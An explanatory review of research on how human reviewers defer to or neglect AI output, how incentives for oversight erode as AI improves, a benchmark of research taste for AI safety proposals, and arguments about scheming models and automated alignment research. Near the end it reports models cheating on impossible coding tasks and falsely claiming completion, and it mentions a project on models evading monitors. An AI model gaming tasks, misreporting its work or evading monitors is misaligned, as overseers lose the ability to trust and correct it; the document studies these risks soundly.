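The experiment involved 1,339 working teachers in Greece, and the researchers registered their plan in advance. Each teacher saw one student exercise in their own subject, with a list showing which of its five parts were right. The work already had a mark of 5 out of 10, and the researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given it and the others that an AI had.

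About half the teachers saw work with four parts right, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. The rest saw work with only one part right, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

The outcome is the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one, in either direction. If the fair mark is 8, a teacher who leaves the 5 in place has a gap of 3, and a teacher who gives 7 has a gap of 1.

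| Mark shown | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The study's headline result, that the gap was 22% larger under the AI label, applies only to harsh marks. That figure is adjusted for factors such as the teacher's subject, county and age, and how generously they had marked a sample exercise beforehand. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. Either way, the effect on one student is small, but a school that used the same AI for every exam would repeat it many times.

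The estimate for lenient marks is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, an analysis of both cases together found that the label mattered more for harsh marks. Under either label, teachers also corrected lenient marks less fully than harsh ones, perhaps because they were reluctant to lower a student's mark from 5 to 2.

Goulas and colleagues interpret the result as deference to AI. I think it could also be a loss of generosity. If teachers were simply deferring, they should also have left more of the lenient error in place when they thought an AI had made it, but if anything they left slightly less. The AI label went with lower marks whether the error was harsh or lenient, as we would expect if teachers felt less inclined to be kind when they thought a machine had done the marking. The difference for lenient marks may be chance, so the data can't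 show which explanation is right.

The study's explanation for the effect is less certain than the effect itself. After marking, teachers rated the original grader on qualities such as ability and fairness. Goulas and colleagues attribute 73% of the effect to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. These shares must overlap because they add up to more than 100%. Teachers may also have chosen ratings that justified the marks they had just given.

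The paper is also inconsistent about ability. It reports in one place that teachers rated the human grader's ability higher in both cases, and in another that the AI label raised perceived ability when the mark was harsh. Megalokonomou told the journalist Eric Dolan that teachers rated the AI as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague (Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*).

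### Which teachers the label affected most

For harsh marks, the label made the most difference among humanities teachers (0.53 points), teachers confident with technology (0.49), those under 51 (0.46) and those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44). The effect was small and could be zero among science teachers, older teachers, those less confident with technology and those with only a bachelor's degree. Years of teaching experience made no clear difference.

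The published figures don't quite show that younger, more educated and more confident teachers are the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark, as Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes them. The figures compare how each group treated an AI's mark with how it treated a colleague's, so a group could show a large effect because it corrected colleagues' marks unusually well. Some of the groups' margins of error also overlap, and the researchers advise caution about the differences between groups.

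### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as one would check a person's. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) describes earlier research that distinguishes two kinds of mistake caused by this bias. A doctor makes an omission error by missing a tumour that the software failed to flag, and a commission error by reporting a harmless shadow because the software flagged it. A teacher who leaves an AI's wrong 5 in place makes a commission error.

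Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have already seen, whatever its source. A buyer who has seen a high asking price will probably value the house more highly, even if they know the seller is greedy.

The experiment partly separates anchoring from automation bias. Every teacher saw a mark of 5, so anchoring could affect both groups, and only the label differed. Automation bias could therefore explain the extra 0.30 points under the AI label, but not the 1.38 points that remained under the colleague label, because those teachers didn't think a machine was involved.

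That 1.38 includes trust in a colleague and the teacher's own view of what is fair, so it doesn't measure only anchoring either. Some teachers commented that they consider a student's illness or learning difficulties when marking, so part of the gap may reflect different priorities rather than error.

A rough correction for generosity is possible. A generous teacher gives higher marks in both cases, which shrinks the gap for a harsh mark and widens it for a lenient one. Averaging the two gaps under the colleague label should roughly cancel this out:

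(1.38 + 1.93) / 2 ≈ 1.66

This assumes that teachers are equally generous to good and bad work and that few of them overshot the fair mark. If both assumptions hold, the pull of the first mark, including any trust in the colleague, was more than five times as large as the effect of the AI label.

A trial that included a group marking the work without seeing any mark would give a better answer. The same team has registered such a trial. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) describes a plan for about 1,500 teachers to mark short exercises with no suggestion, with an AI's suggestion, or with a suggestion and a reason for it. The registration gives no results.

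*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a similar effect in pathology, where people's assessments shifted towards an AI's prediction, and more so under time pressure. More experienced practitioners relied on the AI less, whereas experience made no clear difference among the teachers.

### What remains of an independent opinion

A teacher with twenty years of experience has a good idea of what a piece of work deserves, which is much of the reason for having a person check an AI's marks. But a teacher who sees the AI's mark first gives a final mark that mixes the two opinions. In this experiment, teachers could work out the fair mark by counting correct answers, yet their average final mark was still 1.4 to 1.9 points out. It would have been 3 points out if they had left the error alone.

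Two teachers who review the same wrong mark of 5 will tend to err in the same direction, as AI judges on a panel do. A second reviewer therefore adds less than a second person who marks the work from scratch, and a human review that starts from the AI's mark shouldn't count as a fully independent vote.

People can also trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. In an experiment described in an interview with MIT IDE, a research centre for the digital economy, when the AI was very confident, fact-checkers who could see its score did worse than the AI would have done alone.

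These findings are compatible with the teachers' results. A reviewer who always settles halfway between their own opinion and the AI's will seem to trust the AI too little when it is right and too much when it is wrong. Goulas and colleagues showed teachers only wrong marks, so their experiment could detect only too much trust.

Reviewers can also mistake shared information for extra evidence. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Alex Moehring describes a study in which radiologists with an AI tool did no better on average than those without it, although the AI alone outperformed about three quarters of them. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, but they also didn't account for how often it was based on information they had already used. If a radiologist and an AI both suspect a tumour because of the same shadow, their agreement is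 weaker evidence than two separate findings.

An obvious remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) indirectly supports this. In a preregistered experiment, people saw an arbitrary number either before or after relevant background information, then estimated a quantity. The researchers divided the estimate's distance from the arbitrary number by the true value's distance from it, so 0 means that a person repeated the number and 1 means that their estimate was as far from it as the true value. The average was 0.51 when the number came before the information and 0.68 when it came after. Seeing the information first seems to reduce the number's influence without removing it, but participants didn't record an estimate before seeing the number, and the number wasn't an AI's verdict.

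The engineers who audited SWE-Bench Pro for OpenAI formed their own opinions before seeing the AI analysis. No comparison group saw the analysis first, so the order may not be why the engineers found more broken tasks.

Recording a reviewer's first judgement preserves an independent opinion to compare with the AI's, even if the reviewer later changes their mind. But the reviewer has to do the whole job, which removes most of the time saved by using AI. An organisation could instead do this for a random sample, to learn how often its reviewers and its AI really disagree.

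### Why checking weakens as AI improves

Automation bias and approval fatigue are failings in the reviewer. In a 2025 paper, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, operations economists at the Wharton School, explain why even an alert and perfectly rational reviewer might stop checking, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose that checking an item costs the reviewer c in time and effort, that the AI's output is wrong with probability p, and that a check always finds the error. If the reviewer earns a reward R for catching an error, the expected gain from a check is p × R. Checking is worthwhile only if p × R is at least c, so

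R ≥ c / p

If checking a mark takes €1 worth of effort and one mark in ten is wrong, the reward for correcting an error must be at least €10 to make checking worthwhile. If only one in twenty is wrong, the minimum rises to €20.

A higher reward per error caught doesn't by itself make checking more expensive overall, because the firm pays it less often. Checking does become more expensive when the firm can't pay for catches and pays for correct final marks instead. A reviewer who never checks then earns R whenever the AI is right. Checking adds only p × R to their expected pay, so R must still be at least c / p, but the firm now pays it on every correct mark.

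| AI error rate | Minimum reward | Firm's cost per mark if it pays for caught errors | Firm's cost per mark if it pays for correct marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €10 | €1 | €10 |
| 5% | €20 | €1 | €20 |
| 1% | €100 | €1 | €100 |

With a fixed reward, a more accurate AI can therefore lead to more errors in the final marks. At €20 per correct mark, a reviewer facing a 6% error rate gains an average of €1.20 from each check and catches every error. If the error rate falls to 4%, the average gain drops to €0.80, so the reviewer stops checking and the final error rate rises from zero to 4%.

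The full model in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* also includes the firm's choices. The firm may delay adopting a better AI, run it without human review and accept the failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. It may do so even when a person and the better AI together would produce the best outcome.

Under the model, an AI with predictable weaknesses is also better. Suppose an AI gets 5% of marks wrong, but a fifth of the exercises involve diagrams and all its mistakes are in those. The error rate for the diagram exercises is 25%, so the minimum reward falls from €20 to €4, and nobody needs to check the rest. Cachon therefore values people who know when to leave a task to the AI and when to step in. Making checks easier helps too, since if p halves, halving c keeps the minimum reward the same.

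In Qi and Wang's model, workers who overrate the AI cut their effort too much, and over some range a more capable AI makes the combined results worse. Workers who underrate it still benefit as it improves, but more slowly. In the simple version above, a €20 reward is enough to make reviewers check when the true error rate is 5%, but a reviewer who believes the rate is 1% expects to earn only 20 cents per check and won't do it.

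Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that more elaborate pay schemes don't solve the problem if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final work. The required payment still grows without limit as errors become rarer, though possibly much more slowly. For workers indifferent to risk, the minimum payment the paper derives grows with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the error rate. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01% doubles that minimum, whereas simple payment per correct answer would have to rise a hundredfold.

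The proof assumes that pay can't fall below zero, which rules out fines. A doctor who could lose their licence over a missed error has a reason to check, and this model leaves that reason out.

Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors among the AI's outputs and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they catch. If 5% of marks contain a planted error and each check costs €1, a €20 bonus covers the cost of checking on average, however good the AI becomes. Planting errors would also make mistakes more common, which might help reviewers notice them. The method works only if reviewers can't recognise the planted errors without checking.

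Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on survey and protein data, but their simulated workers respond to pay exactly as the theory assumes, and real reviewers may not. Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in less effort when an AI's prediction was confident, which is consistent with the model, but *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes the role of incentives in work with AI as largely unexplored. The model also does little to explain the Greek teachers' behaviour, since they had no pay at stake and needed only a few seconds to count the correct answers.

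## Experts and models judging AI safety research

The Greek teachers could have found the fair mark by counting correct answers, but evaluators of AI safety research, which aims to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, often have no such objective measure. Researchers can't test whether a future model would deceive its developers before it exists, and they can't responsibly release a dangerous model to see what it does. Instead, they study weaker models and judge how far the results apply to stronger ones. Whether a study is worth doing depends on what future AI will be like and which dangers matter most, so evaluators have to rely on their prior beliefs.

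AI companies want models to help with safety research, which may otherwise fall behind as AI speeds up the rest of AI development. A model that does research must tell good projects from poor ones, an ability researchers call taste. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) describes a benchmark for this ability, built at Anthropic and its fellowship programme. Nobody knows which proposals are best, so the benchmark counts a model's answer as correct when it matches an experienced researcher's preference.

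### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that safety researchers had written for Anthropic's fellows, who have four months to complete a project. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote questions that might have led to these proposals. One question was what research would help when defences against malicious instructions do well on standard tests but new attacks still get through. The team added some questions of its own and kept 45.

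Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 new proposals for each question. It graded them in groups of four and kept the best of each group. A further selection favoured proposals that resembled the human ones, leaving three per question, or 135 in all. One proposal was to test whether a model gets better at evading a monitor after reading transcripts of its own monitored work.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher). Four researchers read each set of three proposals and stated how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes to assess each proposal alone and four more to discuss it.

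The team measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two people in the other pair. Choosing at random would produce 50% agreement.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Experienced researchers working alone agreed barely more often than chance. Discussion didn't improve agreement overall, and afterwards agreement was clearly above chance only for strongly held preferences. Even the rise from 59% to 68% could be luck, because those figures are based on 70 and 58 comparisons.

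The recorded discussions suggest why agreement was so low. Claude Fable 5 sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause, and because a model did the sorting, the shares are rough. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, feasibility and novelty. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know of earlier work. Discussion can fix a misreading, but it is less likely to settle a difference in priorities. For example, two researchers disagreed about a project to check whether jailbreaks, which trick a model into ignoring its rules, leave detectable traces. One liked it as a simple first step, the other found it unoriginal, and both kept their rankings after discussing it.

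For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten appearances. That left 92 pairs, most of them comparing proposals for different questions. Other researchers' scores supported the first researcher's preference 77% of the time. This estimate combines scores from different people because, in many pairs, nobody else had scored both proposals. In their summary, Baig and colleagues report 83% agreement where one other researcher had scored both, but that covers only 50 pairs.

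### Nineteen models close to chance

Each model received the researchers' instructions and predicted which proposal a given researcher had preferred. The team averaged each model's answers over both orders of the proposals, with and without the original questions.

| Accuracy | Models |
|---|---|
| 55–60% | Fable 5 (60), Kimi K3 (59), Grok 4.5 (58), Gemini 3.5 Flash (56), Sonnet 4.6 (56), Haiku 4.5 (56), Opus 4.8 (55) |
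| 50–54% | Opus 4.5 (54), Sonnet 5 (52), Qwen3.7-Max (52), Opus 5 (51), Muse Spark 1.1 (51) |
| Below 50% | Opus 4.7 (49), three GPT-5.6 models (48 each), GLM 5.2 (46), Opus 4.6 (45), Gemini 3.1 Pro (41) |

With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score within about 10 points of 50%. Baig and colleagues describe Fable 5, which scored 60%, as narrowly above chance, but I would expect the best of 19 independent guessers to score about the same. Fable 5's rise from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning is better evidence that it has some skill. It also rose from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time, though on the same 92 pairs.

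The gap between 60% and 77% is harder to interpret than it looks. In a forum discussion of *TASTE*, one reader pointed out that the researchers, unlike the models, had talked to one another. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. Another reader doubted that people could form a considered opinion in ten minutes per proposal, or that models could do so in a short answer without a web search.

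The gap also depends on four proposals that appear ten times each. On the 52 pairs without them, Fable 5 scores 62% and the researchers about 70%.

The way the team made the proposals may have put models at a disadvantage. Opus 4.6 had already discarded the proposals it considered weak, so the remaining faults were more likely to be ones that a model overlooks. No researcher had discarded proposals with faults that people notice. Opus 4.6 scored 45%, which fits this explanation but is also consistent with guessing.

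### Where models and experts parted

Models did worst on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. When shown the question, Fable 5 matched the researcher's preference in 31% of these pairs, compared with 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. The 18 same-question pairs account for about two thirds of its shortfall against the researchers.

Everyone was told to judge the idea itself rather than how well it answered the question, but the models seem to have done the opposite. A classifier labelled 42% of their written justifications for these pairs as based mainly on the question, compared with 5% for the other pairs. Hiding the question raised the average accuracy of five leading models by 17 points. There were only 18 of these pairs, but 16 of the 19 models scored below 50% on them when the question was visible.

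Baig and colleagues also had five models rate which proposal in each pair was more important, more feasible and more novel. They correlated these ratings with both the models' and the researchers' preferences.

| Quality, as rated by the models | Correlation with models' preferences | Correlation with researchers' preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| Feasibility | −0.44 to −0.28 | −0.42 to −0.29 |
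| Novelty | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

Models preferred the proposals they rated as important, but those ratings hardly predicted the researchers' preferences. The models' novelty ratings predicted them better, but had almost no effect on the models' choices. Under simple assumptions, a correlation of 0.51 with the researchers' preferences would pick a researcher's favourite about 70% of the time, more often than any of the 19 models did. However, that correlation comes from the best of five models, selected after the results were known, so it needs testing on new proposals.

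This looks like a difference in priorities, since the models could recognise what the researchers valued. It may be partly because the researchers were instructed to penalise ideas that added nothing to well-known published work. The weak link for importance is harder to explain, because the researchers may have had a different view of which projects were important.

### Whether matching expert taste is good judgement

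Filtering for agreement makes the labels more reliable, but it removes many of the cases in which experts' priors matter most. Only 18 of 285 comparisons between proposals for the same question passed both the confidence and score filters. The remaining pairs show where researchers share a taste, or where one confident researcher's taste happens to match other people's, but they can't show whether a researcher with an unusual view was right.

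Baig and colleagues also chose the filters partly by checking which ones raised agreement in the same data, so the 77% may be somewhat high. When four of the ten researchers scored proposals for another 24 questions, they agreed much less. The team therefore considers those data lower in quality. That may be right, but the low agreement could also reflect real differences of opinion about the proposals.

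The labels also come mostly from three researchers, who supplied 79 of the 92, including 38 from one person. A model can therefore improve its score by learning those researchers' habits. Adding examples of past ratings to the instructions raised Kimi K3's score from 59% to 66%, the best result in the main comparison of prompts. But models' explanations often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Opus 5 did worse with examples, but improved from 51% to 62% when asked for its own opinion instead of a prediction.

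Even careful human judges can disagree widely, as they did in one small trial. In December 2025 the team had an AI system write 40 proposals, picked the best two and entered them in a real selection for the fellowship without revealing their origin. Nobody noticed that a model had written them. One came 37th of 74 and the other came last, although it had been a favourite of three people who study research taste. Two proposals are too few to prove much.

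Outcomes would be a better standard than preferences if anyone could measure them well. *TastyBench*, an earlier project, measured outcomes by how quickly papers gain citations. Models predicted citation speed badly, and the project's creators suspect it is a flawed measure of taste.

Another approach is to evaluate arguments instead of projects, since people can often agree that an argument is weak without agreeing on the conclusion. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. One researcher rated nearly all the arguments, and four to six people rated about 50 of them and discussed them for seven to eight hours in total. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reports that the level of expert agreement implies a model's correlation with the ratings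 can reach at most about 0.85.

These ratings make up 60% of Cooper and colleagues' wider index, on which Opus 5 came first with 73.6 out of an estimated 91. The same model was close to chance at predicting preferences on TASTE. This gap may mean that recognising a bad argument and choosing a good project are different skills, but it could also come from TASTE's noisier labels.

Researchers can also train models on expert ratings. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that a model trained on ratings of arguments came closer to the experts' judgements, mainly by getting better at spotting poor critiques. Developers could then use judges like this to reward other models during training, but those models would also learn any errors the experts share.

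### How training for approval selects errors

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Security Institute, explains why it could be dangerous to have AI agents research the safety of their successors. In the plan it considers, the agents' research leads to an estimate of the chance that the next model is scheming, meaning that it strategically pursues a hidden goal. If the chance seems low enough, the developer releases the model, which then researches the safety of the one after it.

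Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents aren't trying to sabotage the research, but argue that the estimate could still be badly wrong because it depends on judgements that people make poorly, with errors that lean in the same direction. Their example is the aether, the invisible medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. A benchmark built from those physicists' preferences, keeping only the items they agreed on, would have marked a sceptic wrong. Later experiments and theory corrected the physicists, but people might discover an error in a safety assessment only after a dangerous model has been released.

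The argument's next step is that training for human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose an agent's work contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, and training eliminates each kind in the same proportions:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 80 | 8 |
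| Subtle errors | 20 | 18 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 74 | 9 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 26 | 17 |

The work now contains 26 errors instead of 100, but reviewers catch only 35% of them, down from 74%. A developer who counts the errors that reviewers catch will see an 88% drop, although the number reviewers miss has fallen by only a third.

In this example, training makes nothing worse, but the danger grows if training also teaches agents to make mistakes more convincing, or if agents produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry. Ten times as much work at the same standard would contain about 170 missed errors. An expert's priors can add to the problem, since training may reward whatever fits them. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists raters' idiosyncratic priors and limited attention among the sources of systematic error in training.

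Selecting against visible errors almost necessarily leaves the less visible ones. The evidence that models learn to produce convincing errors is more limited. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of attempts. These results show that models sometimes try to appear successful, but the developers caught this behavior. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to find.

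Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI agents to make mistakes that no human colleague would make and that reviewers may not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. This example is hypothetical, and they don't compare how often reviewers catch human and AI mistakes in real safety research. Unfamiliar mistakes could even be easier to spot, as this file name would be for anyone who saw it.

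Their third concern is that the safety of a very capable AI may depend on arguments that people can't follow at all, perhaps because the arguments use concepts with no human equivalent. Even careful reviewers then couldn't find the errors. This is a prediction about future research, and there is no data for or against it yet.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

Even if each paper is sound, people can draw the wrong conclusion from a collection of them. Suppose a model is equally likely to be scheming or safe, and ten papers each report a reassuring result. Each result is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the ten results together are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely for a safe model as for a scheming one. The chance that the model is scheming is then

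1 / (1 + 1,024) ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave. There is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the tests would reassure us about a scheming model just as easily as about a safe one. The reassuring results are then less surprising for a scheming model. Relative to a safe model, their likelihood is

0.9 × (1 / 1,024) + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101

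The chance of scheming is therefore 0.101 / (1 + 0.101) ≈ 9.2%, about 90 times as high as the first estimate.

| Reassuring papers | Chance of scheming if papers are independent | Chance if they share the doubtful theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

The mistake hardly matters for one paper but grows with the number of papers. After about ten, further papers based on the same theory add almost nothing, and only a test of the theory itself would help. Agents that can write hundreds of papers therefore make it easier to become overconfident.

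Human researchers share theories too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI because copies of one model have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and different models learn from similar data. The finding that nine AI judges were worth only about two independent votes supports this indirectly, but those judges were labelling sentences. Nobody cited in the argument has measured whether AI-written safety papers reach more correlated conclusions than human-written ones.

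### Research that experiments or proofs can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about evaluation in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). The essay appeared a year before Bowkis and colleagues' paper, so he addresses the general worry rather than their version of it.

Carlsmith's case rests on how well people evaluate different kinds of research. They are best at judging research when success is a single number, such as how often a model gives in to a jailbreak. They also have a good record in experimental science, where new data can contradict a theory, and in mathematics, where others can check a proof. Their record is much weaker in what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy and forecasting distant events, where they mostly have to think and argue.

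Much safety research is experimental. For example, researchers can train a model to misbehave and test whether a method detects the misbehavior. Such experiments run at computer speed, and researchers can inspect a model's internals far more easily than a neuroscientist can inspect a brain. Carlsmith therefore expects people to evaluate this work about as well as they evaluate biology or physics.

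Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced the problems, and also worked on a test the agents hadn't trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This shows that agents can improve a safety score, but it is still a matter of judgement whether a low deception score today means that a much more capable model will be honest.

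The experts in TASTE disagreed even though the proposals were all for experimental research. This is compatible with Carlsmith's view because nobody had run the experiments they were judging. Nearly a quarter of their disagreements were about facts, such as how well a technique would work, and an experiment might settle some of those, though not which result matters more. Experimental feedback therefore makes finished research easier to evaluate than proposals.

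Carlsmith also accepts that a safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to use, is partly conceptual because it combines many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Combining the evidence is the step that worries Bowkis and colleagues most. They and Carlsmith disagree about how much experiments can help with it. Carlsmith proposes using large amounts of automated experimental research to improve evaluation, for example by planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and testing whether people find more of them with AI help. Bowkis and colleagues in effect reply that experiments also involve many small judgements, such as which behaviour to test and how to interpret it, and that these can introduce errors too.

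Yet they suggest a similar experiment, in which one team has an agent hide errors in some papers and another team looks for them with AI help. The results would show which errors reviewers miss, though planted errors may differ from the errors that models still make after training.

### Overconfidence or a different prior

One objection raised in online discussion of Bowkis and colleagues' paper is that people rarely trust delegated work as much as their own. They would know that AI-written research contains errors, so it would change their minds less. On this view, the main harm is wasted effort, because millions of AI papers would persuade people only as much as thousands of human ones. Decision-makers would stay close to their prior beliefs and might look overconfident to anyone who started with different ones.

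Two people can reach the same estimate from the ten papers even if only one of them uses the evidence correctly. Someone who begins with a 50% chance of scheming and wrongly treats the papers as independent will arrive at 0.1%. Someone who begins at 1% and correctly allows for the doubtful theory will also arrive at 0.1%. Readers can't tell from the estimate alone which person made the mistake, so a useful safety assessment should state its starting assumptions and how it combined the results.

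General distrust doesn't solve the problem of shared assumptions, however. Suppose a cautious reader starts by giving the model a 50% chance of being unsafe, and lets each paper multiply the odds that it is safe by only 1.5 instead of 2. The reader's estimate of the chance that it is unsafe falls to 1.7% after ten papers and 0.03% after twenty, while the correct figure stays near 9%. The estimate falls too far because the reader treats a doubt that all the papers share as a separate doubt about each one.

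Neither the original argument nor the objection includes data on how people respond to large amounts of AI-written safety research. Researchers could study this by giving people a growing set of papers that share a known flaw and recording how their estimates change. Checking the final estimates against reality is much harder. A weather forecaster can compare hundreds of forecasts with the weather that followed, but a developer releases only a few major models, and a scheming one might behave well for a long time.
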